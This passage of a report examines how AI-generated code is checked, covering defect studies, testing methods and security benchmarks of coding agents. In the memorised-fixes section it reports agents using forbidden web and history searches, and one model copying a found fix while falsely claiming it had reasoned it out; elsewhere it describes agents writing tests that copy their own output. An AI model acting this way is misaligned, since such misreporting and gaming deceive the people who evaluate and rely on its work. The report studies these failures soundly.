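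A colleague now reads the script, because deleting customer data is hard to reverse and reading forty lines takes only ten minutes. The engineer also runs the whole script on the copy and counts the orders before and after. This test is needed because a database may have a rule that deletes a customer's orders along with the account, and reading the script wouldn't reveal it.

Before the real run, she backs up the live database, restores the backup to a spare server, and notes how long that takes. She repeats the dry run on live data because the copy is a week old and some customers may have come back since. None has. She gives the script its own login, which can change only the accounts table, and has it mark accounts as closed instead of deleting them.

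The first run covers 50 accounts from the approved list, unlike Atlassian's trial, which used identifiers from a different list. The script makes its changes in a transaction, which the database applies either completely or not at all, and cancels them all if the number of changed accounts isn't exactly 50. The script processes the other 3,950 accounts the next day. After a month without complaints, she permanently deletes the closed accounts and withdraws the login.

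All this might take her half a day, for a script the agent wrote in a few minutes. She would spend most of that time on the list of accounts, where both mistakes were. If the script only renamed files in a folder she had already copied, she could skip nearly all of this work and check the folder afterwards.

### Personal tools

Personal tools are the least controversial use of AI-generated code, because their author is usually the only person a bug can hurt. Willison had published more than 80 vibe-coded experiments by March 2025, and he counted 244 tools in his collection in late 2026.

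People check such tools by using them. Willison says he would rather have a tool its maker has used every day for two weeks than one with beautiful documentation and thorough tests, because an agent can now produce both in half an hour. His standard works well for a tool whose output the owner sees, such as an image cropper or a unit converter.

Treating code as throwaway works badly for anything that runs unattended. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied a personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs. The system had 4,286 unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately, but its failures still went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. The failures that lasted longest were in the connections between components, which no test covered. In the worst kind, a language model inside the system turned an error into fluent, plausible text and delivered it to the user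 as content. This was a single, elaborate system, but a home-made backup script can also fail unnoticed. Its owner should have it send a short message after each run with a number they would recognise as wrong, such as how many files it copied, and should treat a missing message as a failure.

The other protection is to restrict what the tool can reach. Willison praised Anthropic's Claude Artifacts, as it worked in early 2025, for running generated programs in a locked-down part of a web page, where they could load only approved software libraries and couldn't contact other sites. A tool confined in this way can hardly leak a password or run up a bill, but it also can't fetch online data such as the weather. A tool that needs the internet should have a spending limit and a key that works for only one service. Willison advises beginners to ask someone more experienced to look at anything they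 plan to share.

### Prototypes, and how they become permanent

A prototype is built to answer a question, such as whether a payment service returns the information a team needs or whether customers can find a button. The team should check the answer, but nobody needs to read the code as long as it runs on invented data and has no access to real systems. *Replit for API Prototyping Not Production*, by the investment research firm Sacra, describes a business that works this way. Product staff there use Replit to try out services such as Stripe and Plaid, then turn what they learn into a design document. Engineers rebuild the feature inside the company's own systems, and none of the generated code ships.

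Not every team is so strict. *Lost in Code Generation* (2025) points out that managers have always been tempted to treat a prototype with a polished interface as a finished product. Vibe coding adds to the temptation because the prototype now works too. It also removes a safeguard, because the engineers who built earlier prototypes generally knew what they had left out and could object to a launch, but a person who can't program doesn't know, for example, that the login page never limits password attempts.

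In *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) report that inconsistent architecture, security weaknesses and maintenance work accumulate in such code. Their experience report is based partly on several early product versions that they built in-house, and it does not measure how often these problems occur.

We don't know how often prototypes end up in production. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 266 academic and practitioner sources up to September 2026 in *Vibe Coding in Software Development*. The sources report prototyping more often than production use, but that count shows what people write about, not what became of any prototype. The review lists production use among the subjects that still need research.

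One reason for the gap may be that throwaway code often comes into lasting use without any distinct event that could be counted. *Software as Content* (2026), which argues for generating software on demand, describes how a user might request an application for one task, find it useful, save it as a template and pass it on to others who adapt it further. Since nobody launches a product during this process, the question of whether the code is ready for launch never comes up.

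An expiry date on a prototype forces someone to review it. If its hosting or database login stops working after, say, 60 days, someone has to decide whether to renew it, and can ask then who uses the prototype and what data it holds. A calendar reminder is weaker because the prototype keeps running if everyone ignores the reminder.

A forgotten prototype can do little harm if its accounts are separate from production's. Emeni (2026), in *How enterprises should separate development and production for vibe-coded apps*, argues that development and production need different data, passwords and network access, and that two versions of the code sharing a database aren't separate. Supabase, a database company, makes "never work directly on production" the first rule in its guide for vibe coders. Emeni writes for Northflank, a hosting company, and both firms profit when customers run more environments,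 but the Replit deletion supports their advice. In a talk summarised in *Disposable Implementations* (Treude, 2026), the engineer Kanat-Alexander makes a similar point about design, that software stays disposable if its failure would matter little and few other systems depend on it. A team can therefore keep software disposable on purpose, for instance by denying it access to customer data.

The most thorough defence is to throw the prototype away and write a production version. In 2014 Martin Fowler recommended that teams plan to discard code they had outgrown, and agents have since made writing the replacement much easier. Treude warns that they haven't made it equally easy to recover what the old code contained. He imagines a service with a retry safeguard that someone added after an incident and never documented or tested. An agent that rebuilds the service from its requirements leaves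 the safeguard out, and the new version still passes every test.

Treude also cites a small experiment on what it takes to avoid this. Bartz-Beielstein had Claude Opus 5.5 rebuild a deleted 239-line module three times from written records of its purpose, design decisions and tests. All three versions passed all 37 checks, but the records ran to 805 lines, more than three times the module's length. A two-week-old prototype has hardly any such history, so a page of notes may be enough to rebuild it properly. After a year of real customers and fixes, the same rewrite is a migration project, and the team has to find out what each odd-looking line was for before it can safely leave any out.

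## Checking that the code does what was asked

An engineer can often accept a one-off script by checking its result. Production code has to handle orders, files and customers that don't exist yet, so nobody can check those results before release. Teams usually trust the code because it passes its tests. How much they should rely on those tests depends on which mistakes models tend to make and on who wrote the tests.

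### The usual mistakes

Models sometimes write code that uses a variable nobody created or a function that a library doesn't have. Liu and colleagues ran static analysis on the AI-signed commits they collected and found 28,931 errors that could make a program fail, of which 23,856 were undefined names. These errors came from only 1,650 commits, or about one in 180. One forgotten import can set off dozens of warnings, so the raw count makes the problem look more widespread than it is.

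One of these errors was in Firecrawl, a popular web-scraping tool. Devin, an agent sold by Cognition, edited a method that accepts a web address and three optional settings. The new code passed these to a second method along with an undefined fourth setting, `cache`. Python looks up a name only when it reaches the line that uses it, so the file loaded normally and the rest of Firecrawl kept working, but any call to the edited method crashed. The maintainer fixed it 42 days later by deleting the extra setting.

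Several easy checks would have caught this bug on the first day. Pylint, a free static analysis tool for Python, reports undefined names in seconds without running the code. A single test that called the method with any address would have crashed, even with a fake server, but tests of Firecrawl's other methods would have missed the bug, however many there were. Careful reading might also have caught it, though the faulty line, `cache=cache`, looks just like the correct lines around it.

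The warning would not have shown how to fix the bug, though. The maintainer could delete `cache` or add it as a user setting, and either change would remove Pylint's warning. To choose between them, the maintainer has to know whether users were supposed to control caching.

Other generated code hides errors. In ArchiveBox, a tool for saving web pages, Claude Code wrote a step that reads a metadata file and ignores any error. If the file is damaged, the program continues without the metadata and doesn't report a problem. Someone fixed this case within hours, but overly broad error handling was the most common issue of any kind in the study, with 41,374 instances. Liu and colleagues class it as a code smell because the program doesn't crash, but it is dangerous because the program keeps running as if nothing were wrong. Static analysis can flag the pattern but can't determine whether ignoring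 the error was sensible. The best check is to give the program a damaged file and see whether it reports an error.

Edge cases are unusual but legitimate inputs. For one task, the research group METR asked an agent to write a function that cuts text at a given number of visible characters. A family emoji looks like one character but consists of several joined together, so a careless function would split it. Trying that function on a few English sentences would not reveal the error. The project's maintainers had written 26 tests for this small function, including Hindi and Chinese text, emoji with different skin tones, negative positions and end points beyond the end of the text.

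The hardest mistake to detect is code that works but is based on a misreading of the request. Suppose the engineer in the web shop asks an agent to show prices in euros, and the agent multiplies every dollar price by the exchange rate. A $20 shirt now costs €18.40. The company wanted the fixed euro prices that its sales team had already set, which put the shirt at €19.99. The code doesn't crash, triggers no warnings and converts the prices correctly, so only someone who knows what the company wanted can see that it is wrong.

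### Is human code any better?

In a large laboratory comparison, the results depended on the model, the language and the unit of measurement. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) collected 507,044 human-written functions from nearly 17,000 open-source projects, had three models each write a version from the function's description, and ran static analysis on all four versions. The first two rows below come from the study. The last two are approximate because they divide the study's warning totals by the average length of the functions.

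| | Human | ChatGPT | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions with a warning | 55% | 39% | 61% | 62% |
| Java functions with a warning | 34% | 35% | 70% | 27% |
| Python warnings per 100 lines | 12 | 9 | 22 | 45 |
| Java warnings per 100 lines | 7 | 9 | 16 | 9 |

Human code ranks in the middle for warnings per function. It compares better per line, because the models' functions were about half as long. Nearly half of the warnings about human Python were for using parts of an object that its author had marked as internal, which programmers often do on purpose. Excluding those, human Python has about 6 warnings per 100 lines, fewer than Python from any of the models.

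None of this measures whether the code works, because the researchers never ran it. Most of the warnings about the models' code were for things like unused inputs and leftover debugging messages, which are untidy but often harmless. The models are also long out of date. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) tested a much newer one, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks and still found defects in about two thirds of its answers. But they chose the tasks from those most likely to produce warnings, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary work.

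Studies of merged code get closer to real defects, because they count what somebody later had to fix. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from five coding agents and 5,044 from people in the same set of popular repositories. They checked whether a bug fix changed any of the same files within 30 days of each one. A model then judged whether the fix corrected something the original change had broken, and it agreed with human judges about as well as they agreed with each other. Bug fixes to the same files followed 22.9% of the agents' changes, but only 4.5% of the changes had a fix that the model judged to correct something they had broken.

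In the period when both groups could be compared, 3.7% of the agents' changes and 2.3% of the human changes needed a fix. Within the same repository, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The relative difference is sizeable, but it amounts to only one or two extra fixes per hundred changes. The number of commits was the only thing visible at the time of merging that did much to predict which changes would need a fix. Within a repository, an agent's pull request with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing one. A team could reasonably look more closely at agent pull requests with many commits.

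Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, found a similar gap by following lines of code in 182 repositories for up to a year. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines, compared with 2.7% of the human lines. After adjustment for repository and file type, the agents' rate was 51% higher. The two groups of lines had similar rates of change overall, so the difference was in the reasons for the changes.

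The evidence on reverts, in which a team undoes a whole change, is less clear. Xia and Miller's estimate for agents ranges from 43% fewer reverts than for people to three and a half times as many. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of public repositories, reports that teams reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. Teams also reverted commits by the agent Aider less often than human commits, but reverted those by OpenHands, another agent, more often. But reverts are a poor measure of defects, because most bugs can be fixed without undoing the whole change. For example, Firecrawl's maintainer removed one setting and kept the rest of Devin's change.

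The census also offers some evidence that AI code causes fewer bugs. When a person fixed a bug in a file, the commit just before the fix was AI-written less often than chance would predict. This evidence is less persuasive because the census didn't count fixes by agents. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that wrote a faulty change also made about 70% of the fixes, so the census may miss most repairs to AI code. The census presents the bug-fix result as its weakest evidence because many recent commits are missing from its data.

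Even careful studies can reach different answers from the same code. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) analysed in 88 ways how soon later commits changed 854,139 lines. When they counted each line as independent evidence, 15 of the 22 analyses for Devin suggested that its code needed changing sooner than human code. Only 3 did once they accounted for how often one commit changes many lines in the same repository. When they applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the higher rate of bug fixes depended on how they sorted commits into fixes and other changes.

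The result from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues is the most convincing of these, because they checked what each fix was for. Agents' merged changes probably needed fixing about one and a half times as often as human ones in 2025, though the human rate was low. The agents' pull requests in that study date from December 2024 to July 2025, so newer agents may well have closed the gap. None of these studies gave agents and people the same work. The real gap was larger than it looks if teams gave agents easier tasks, and smaller if they gave them tedious jobs in neglected code.

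The share of pull requests that get merged is a simpler measure, but it can mislead, because a maintainer may turn down working code when somebody else has already solved the problem, or may merge code only after repairing it. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which examined 717 pull requests by hand, concludes that the outcome alone is a bad guide to an agent's performance. That caution applies to *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), which reports that maintainers merged 71% of 33,596 pull requests from agents, and that the unmerged ones tended to be larger and to fail more automated checks.

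### Why passing the tests is weak evidence

A passing test shows only that the program gives the correct result for one chosen input. How well passing tests predict correct results for other inputs depends on how well the tests represent real use, and a program that passes can still break something the tests don't cover.

Code that passes its tests can still be unfit to merge. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the maintainers' tests, which it couldn't see, on 38% of its attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 attempts in detail and found none that could be merged without changes. The four that had passed would have needed an estimated 26 minutes of further work on average, about a third of the time the original developers took for a typical task. All four lacked adequate tests of their own,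 three had poor documentation, and one got the core functionality wrong.

The sample was tiny, METR's staff were not the maintainers, and both projects had high standards. METR (2026) addressed several of these weaknesses in a larger study based on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Four active maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

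The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers disagree with each other and change their minds, so METR treated 68% as the best score anyone could expect. Even after adjusting for that baseline, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

Many of these rejections were for code quality, such as ignoring the project's conventions, and code like that may still do what was asked. But the maintainers also rejected patches that had passed the tests even though they hadn't solved the problem or had broken something else. The models were at a disadvantage in this comparison because they had a single attempt and no chance to respond to comments, though METR also made it easier for them by telling the maintainers not to mind if a patch came without tests.

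The newest models in the study, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were more than a year old by late 2026, so the gap has probably narrowed. Between Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality, one of the maintainers' main complaints. Benchmark makers have also begun to grade more than whether code passes tests. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark for which more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from their own projects and defined what they would accept. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, it combines hidden tests with a maintainer's checklist that covers correct behaviour, damage to existing features and the project's conventions. Cognition has an interest in how its own coding agent, Devin, ranks, but this combination is a good standard for a company to copy.

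Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI notes that tests from a pull request are sometimes too strict, because whoever wrote them meant to confirm one particular solution. METR checked 27 problems for this and found one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. A failed test is therefore worth checking before anyone tells an agent to change the code until it passes.

### When the agent writes its own tests

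METR's two studies used tests that people had written for the same problem. In everyday work, the agent usually writes the tests along with the code, so passing them is weaker evidence that the code does what was asked. In METR's 2025 study, 14 of the 15 attempts staff reviewed lacked adequate tests for major parts of the task, even though METR had spent hours refining its instructions, mostly those on testing and submitting the work.

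In *AI usage generates a fragile codebase*, Merz (2026) reports that agents at two large technology companies where he has worked wrote many tests for trivial code that merely stores or returns a value. Their tests of the whole application tended to cover only one type of user or only simple interactions. This is one engineer's experience, but it fits METR's finding.

Merz adds that the gaps don't show up in line coverage, the percentage of lines that run during the tests. Low coverage is a useful warning. In Firecrawl, a coverage report would have shown that no test ran the faulty line. High coverage is much less informative, because a test can run a line without checking the result. An agent told to reach 90% can do so with tests that would pass whatever the code returned.

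More tests from the same agent don't help if it misread the request. An agent that interprets "prices in euros" as converting dollars will write a test that converts $20 and expects €18.40. It may even run its code first and copy the output into the test as the expected answer, so the test passes even if the code is wrong. When an engineer later corrects the price to €19.99, the test will fail, and an agent told to make all tests pass might change the price back.

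### Tests from somebody else

The most direct remedy is for someone other than the coding agent to decide the right answers, preferably before the code is written. For the euro prices, the sales team could supply five products as tests, with the price each should show, including one on sale and one without a euro price yet. That takes a few minutes, and the first product would expose the misreading. The team should also stop the agent from editing these tests, for instance by having the merge system reject changes to them that a person hasn't approved.

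METR's 2025 study gives some evidence that independent tests work. Of the 15 attempts the staff reviewed, 12 got the main function wrong, and 11 of those had failed the maintainers' tests. So the tests were good at finding broken features, but they missed almost everything else wrong with the code. It helped that the tests were hidden from the agent, because it couldn't write code that handled only the tested cases. But hiding the tests didn't stop it from coming across the human solution on GitHub in several runs, which METR had to exclude.

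A second agent can write the tests if it sees the request but not the code, so that it can't copy the program's output as the expected answers. But if the request is ambiguous, two copies of the same model may well misread it the same way. It is better to have the second agent think up edge cases and a person confirm the expected answers.

The next three methods find gaps that a list of examples leaves. None of the studies above tried them on agents' code, so the argument for using them here is based on how they work.

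### Property-based testing

In property-based testing, the engineer states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates hundreds of inputs to try to break it. A shop might require that a refund never exceeds the payment, or that adding an item to a basket and then removing it leaves the total unchanged. The engineer doesn't need to know the right total for any particular basket. Hypothesis, one of the two projects in METR's 2025 study, is a property-based testing tool for Python.

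The rule has to be one that the likely mistakes would break. For the function that cuts text, a good rule is that asking for the first five visible characters should return exactly five. The more obvious rule, that joining the two pieces should restore the original, is weaker because it holds even when the function cuts a family emoji in half. The tool must also generate emoji, since plain English letters won't expose the bug under either rule.

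The chance of finding a bug also depends on how many inputs the tool generates. If a bug affects 1% of those inputs, a run of 100 will find it about 63% of the time, and a run of 1,000 almost always will. If it affects one input in 10,000, a run of 1,000 will find it only about 10% of the time. Engineers therefore tell the tool to favour awkward values such as zero, empty lists and the last day of February.

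### Mutation testing

Mutation testing checks the tests rather than the code. A tool makes a small change to the program, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and runs the tests again. If the tests still pass, they do not detect that mistake.

Suppose the shop offers free delivery on orders of €50 or more, and the agent has written tests for orders of €20 and €80. These run every line of the rule, so coverage is 100%. The tool then changes "€50 or more" to "more than €50", and both tests still pass. This shows that no test checks an order of exactly €50, so the team can add one. The method is a good way to catch the shallow tests that Merz describes, because an agent can't satisfy it just by running every line.

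Mutation testing is slow because each change it makes to the code needs another run of the tests. With a two-minute test suite, 1,000 changes would take more than 33 hours one after another, so it makes sense to test only the lines in the current pull request. Some changes don't affect what the program does, and somebody has to recognise and ignore them.

Mutation testing can't find a misread request either. The tests for the euro conversion might catch every change the tool makes to the exchange-rate calculation even though the shop shows the wrong prices. The tool also can't alter code that the agent should have written but didn't, such as the missing idempotency key in Hall's payment example.

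### Comparing with the old system

When new code replaces old code, the team can use the old system's output as the expected results. They record real requests, run them through both versions and examine every difference. This was the plan for Böckeler's replacement project. The method suits agents particularly well, because they can rewrite a system much faster than anyone can list everything it does, and the old system's output includes behaviour that no one remembers asking for.

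The method also works for a new feature, as long as most of the system should stay the same. With the euro option switched off, every page of the shop should match its version from the day before. A difference means the change has broken something else. METR's maintainers gave this as one of the reasons for rejecting patches that had passed their tests.

During the comparison, the new version must not have real-world effects, such as charging every customer a second time. The team can connect it to a fake payment service that records the charges it would have made. People then have to sort the differences, since some will be deliberate improvements and others will come from bugs in the old version, some of which customers may rely on.

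The recorded requests also limit what the comparison can find. A week of orders from March contains no Christmas returns, no annual tax report and perhaps no customer who pays with two gift cards. The team has to add such cases by hand, and people who have run the old system for years are the most likely to think of them.

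## What security tests of generated code find

Code that passes functional tests can still be open to attack. Research on this risk in AI-generated code started with GitHub Copilot. In 2021, Pearce and colleagues had Copilot complete programs in situations where security flaws are common, and about 40% of the results were vulnerable (*Asleep at the Keyboard?*).

Later projects report very different numbers. SusVibes, an academic benchmark, found that a good 2025 agent wrote code that worked and was secure for 12% of its tasks. Endor Labs, which sells security software, reported 37% for the best agents of late 2026 on much the same tasks. Veracode, which sells code scanners, reports 73% for the best models on its own tasks. These results are compatible because the projects set different tasks and judged the code in different ways.

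### SusVibes: features that people once got wrong

Django, a popular framework for building websites, has a function that checks a typed password against a scrambled copy the site keeps. The check is slow on purpose, to hold back attackers who guess millions of passwords. An older version skipped the check for accounts without a usable password, so the site replied faster for those accounts than for usernames that didn't exist. An attacker could time the replies to find out that the accounts were real. Django's developers fixed this with a dummy check that takes about as long as a real one.

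In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned 186 such fixes into tasks for coding agents. They took the version of each project from just before the fix and used an agent to remove the flawed code. Another agent then wrote a request for the missing feature, describing what it should do without mentioning the security risk. The agent being tested receives the request and the whole project, and can run its code and revise it.

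The result then goes through two sets of tests. The functional tests, which the project already had, check that the feature works. The security tests, which the original developers added along with their fix, check whether the code contains the old flaw. Before accepting a task, the researchers confirmed that the flawed human version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and that the repaired version passed both. They also read every security test and rewrote any that a different but equally safe solution would have failed.

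The tasks are much closer to real work than the short puzzles in many earlier studies. They come from 100 Python projects that average 236,000 lines, and they cover 79 classes of weakness. The reference solutions average 175 lines. A typical task has 67 functional tests but only three or four security tests.

Zhao and colleagues tested three harnesses with four models each. Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent, an academic harness, produced working code most often, on 57% of the tasks. Its code was both working and secure on only 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions had the old flaw. In the Django task, its version worked but returned immediately for accounts without a usable password, as the old one had. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate of working and secure code, 12.9%, and the twelve pairs averaged about 8%.

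Models that wrote working code more often did not reliably write more secure code. To compare them fairly, the researchers looked only at tasks that all four models had solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote working code least often, produced secure solutions for 30.4% of these tasks, compared with 18.3% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 21.4% for the newer Gemini 3 Pro. But Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most 37 tasks with any one harness, so these gaps represent only a handful of solutions. That is too few to rank the models, but it is enough reason not to treat a high functional score as evidence of security.

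### Does it help to warn the agent?

The agents in SusVibes received a general reminder to consider security. Zhao and colleagues also tried two stronger hints on Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent. In one experiment, the agent chose the likely weaknesses from a list of all the classes in the benchmark, and then wrote the code with those in mind. In the other, the researchers told it which class of weakness the task was about.

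| Instruction | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Choose the likely weaknesses first | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Avoid this class of weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% |

Naming the class gives the agent information that an engineer would rarely have in advance, yet it increased the number of secure solutions by only about six among 186 tasks. Choosing from the list added about five secure solutions but reduced the number of working solutions by about 13. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the hints make the agent defend better against the risk but pay less attention to the feature itself, so it misses requirements or edge cases. These results come from first attempts, so a five-task difference could be partly luck.

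The agent was also poor at predicting which classes of vulnerability a task might involve. It chose about seven per task, though nearly every task had only one. Even so, it missed the right class in more than 40% of the solutions that worked but were insecure.

An instruction that only names a vulnerability class is still vague. An agent warned about timing leaks, for example, still has to work out where they could occur. An experienced engineer would more likely state the requirement itself, such as that a failed login must take equally long whether or not the account exists. The team can also turn such requirements into tests. The experiments did not cover instructions of this kind.

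### Newer agents on the same kind of task

SusVibes tested models from 2025, which are far behind those of late 2026. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026) extends SusVibes to 200 tasks from 108 projects and adds new agents as they come out. The prompt includes an instruction to follow good security practice but no mention that the code once had a flaw.

Scores rose between February and September 2026. In February, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 wrote working code for 45.3% of the tasks and secure code for 6.1%. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that in September, Claude Code with Claude Fable 5.1 wrote working code for 87.2% and secure code for 37.4%. Codex with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 82.1% and 34.1%.

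The other 62.6% of Fable 5.1's solutions either were vulnerable or didn't work. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 wrote 156 working solutions, of which 67 were also secure. The other 89, or 57% of the working ones, still had the flaw. Since nobody can tell in advance which 67 are safe, someone has to check all 156.

The share of working solutions that are also secure is the more useful measure for a team that merges whatever passes its tests. It was about 21% for the leading agent in the SusVibes paper, about 30% for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, 41.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 43% for Fable 5.1. Haynes thinks the similar scores of the last two models, which come from different companies, point to a difficulty in the problem rather than a weakness in one model. That may be so. Claude Opus 5 also scored 43.9%, but three similar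 scores within a few months are too few to show where the limit is, or whether there is one.

A model's security score also depends on the harness it runs in. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reported that the earlier Fable 5 scored 29% for security in Cursor but 19.6% in Claude Code, partly because of timeouts. A company that uses the model in a different harness may not get the published score.

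### A flaw that passes every functional test

One task that Fable 5.1 solved shows how well-tested code can be insecure. It involves CVE-2023-31146, a flaw in the compiler for Vyper, a language for writing smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The compiler translates Vyper code into instructions a machine can run.

Vyper stores a list of numbers as a length followed by the numbers. Before a program reads an item, it compares the item's position with the length and stops if the position is beyond the end. The old compiler replaced a list by writing the new length and then copying the numbers, which is harmless unless the new list takes its numbers from the old one.

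Suppose the list `a` holds a single number, and a program replaces it with a list of the first and second items of `a`. There is no second item, so the program should stop. But the compiled code has already changed the list's length to two, so the bounds check passes and the program reads whatever is in memory after the first number. An attacker who can trigger this may be able to read or overwrite data outside the list.

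The fix was to copy the numbers first and write the length afterwards. Haynes notes that if somebody swapped those two steps back, every functional test in the project would still pass, because ordinary programs would compile and run, and their lists would hold the right numbers. Line coverage wouldn't reveal the flaw either, because the faulty lines run correctly in nearly every test. To catch it, a test has to request an item that doesn't exist from a list that is being replaced. Vyper's developers wrote such tests only after they knew about the problem.

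Fable 5.1 was the only model on the leaderboard to get this right. It took about 90 steps before writing any code, most of them to read other parts of the compiler. The task took 24 minutes and cost $11. Its code copied the items before setting the length and passed all eight hidden tests for this flaw.

Fable 5.1 solved another task in a similar way. Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, once served its error log as an ordinary file, so anyone on the network could open it without logging in. Fable 5.1 read the code that serves such files, noticed that it skips the login check, and made the log require a login. In both cases the danger came from how the new code would interact with code elsewhere in the project, so an agent that looked only at the function it had to write could not have known about it.

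### Memorised fixes

These tasks and their fixes all come from public projects, so a model's training data may include the fixes. If it does, a secure solution doesn't show that the model could have identified the risk without them.

In *Recall, not reasoning*, Compagna (2026) describes how Endor Labs looks for signs that a model has recalled a known fix instead of writing its own. A model that writes its own fix may well arrive at the same idea as the original developers, but it is unlikely to repeat their comments word for word, typos included. In a task from Plone, a content management system, an agent's code included the developers' comments about which file types are safe to display, although nothing in the request mentioned them. Other solutions contained the CVE number of a flaw that nobody had told the agent about.

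By June 2026 Endor Labs had confirmed 182 cases in which agents had recovered an existing fix. In 137 of them, the agent recalled the fix from training. Most of the others involved looking up the project's history or searching the web, which the prompt forbids. In six, the agent found a finished copy elsewhere in the workspace. In one of these, Claude Opus 4.8 was working on Mako, a tool for generating web pages, and found an installed copy of Mako that already had the fix. It copied the code character for character and wrote that this confirmed a solution it had reasoned out independently, though the log of its earlier work contained no such solution.

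The corrections changed some scores a lot. Claude Code with Opus 4.8's security score fell from 23.5% to 14.5%. Part of the change across the leaderboard came from fixing a scoring error. The scoring had counted failed tests without checking which ones they were, so one agent received credit for a secure solution even though it had failed the only security test.

Endor Labs counts a recalled solution as a failure and keeps its task in the denominator, which matters when comparing two runs. It excludes a small number of tasks whose security tests require details that hardly anyone could guess. The published counts imply that 179 of the 200 tasks remain, since 156 is 87.2% of 179 and 67 is 37.4%.

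The table gives the scores under both rules, from Compagna's comparison of three models in Claude Code.

| | Works, recall allowed | Works, recall failed | Secure, recall allowed | Secure, recall failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.0 | 77.1% | 60.3% | 31.8% | 19.6% |
| Opus 5 | 92.2% | 73.7% | 46.4% | 32.4% |
| Fable 5.1 | 93.9% | 87.2% | 41.3% | 37.4% |

Opus 5 ranks as the most secure model if recalled fixes count, and Fable 5.1 does if they don't.

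The rule matters even more for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports that the model wrote working code for 64.8% of the tasks and secure code for 36.9%. Endor Labs had first removed 63 recalled solutions, compared with only 16 for Fable 5.1 under the rules used in September. Fable 5.1's security score is now also 36.9%, one task fewer than before.

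The functional score probably fell from 87.2% to 64.8% because the new model remembered more answers, not because it was much worse at programming. The new scores again fit 179 tasks, with 116 working solutions and 66 secure ones. Recalled solutions count as failures, so a model that remembered every fix would score zero, however good it was at writing secure code. If 50 of the 63 recalled solutions worked, for example, counting them would raise the functional score to about 93%.

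The security score has the same problem. Endor Labs concludes that Fable 5.2 is no more secure than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, because their scores are level. Yet 66 of Fable 5.2's 116 accepted working solutions (57%) were secure, compared with 43% for Fable 5.1 in September. That might be real progress, or the tasks Fable 5.2 had not memorised might be easier to get right. Finding out would require comparing the two models on tasks that neither had recalled.

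Remembering a fix is fine in everyday work. Human programmers rely on what they have seen before, as Compagna acknowledges, and a model that remembers how Django solved its timing problem may write a better login page for somebody else. But nobody has published the fixes for flaws in a company's private billing system, so the score without recalled fixes is the better guide for code like that. Even that score may be too high, because recall is easiest to detect when the model copies text, and a fix that it remembers but words differently may be missed. The score could also be too low, because a language model makes the final decision about each suspicious solution and may mistake an original fix for a recalled one.

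### Veracode: one function at a time

Veracode's tests are smaller and simpler. In its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), each model completes 80 functions from comments that describe what they should do. Each function can be written safely or unsafely. The prompt gives no security advice, and the model has no tools, no project to read and no chance to revise. Veracode then scans the code with its own static analysis tool.

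The tasks cover four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four classes of flaw, with five tasks for each combination:

- In SQL injection, text that a user has typed becomes part of a database command, so an attacker can add commands of their own.
- Weak cryptography means protecting data with an outdated method that attackers can break.
- In cross-site scripting, a user's text becomes part of a web page, and other visitors' browsers run any program hidden in it.
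- In log injection, a user's text goes into the program's log unchanged, so an attacker can add a line break and forge an entry.

The average hardly changed for a long time. It was 55% in spring 2026, and Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) put it at 56% in July, about the same as a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of generated code that compiled without errors rose to nearly 100%. In October the average rose to 62%, which Veracode (2026) called the first meaningful gain since 2025. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%.

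The results for each class of flaw changed much less between July and October, as *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) shows.

| Share of code without the flaw | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |

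Models improved noticeably only on cross-site scripting, which they still get wrong more than four times out of five. The other results in the table barely changed.

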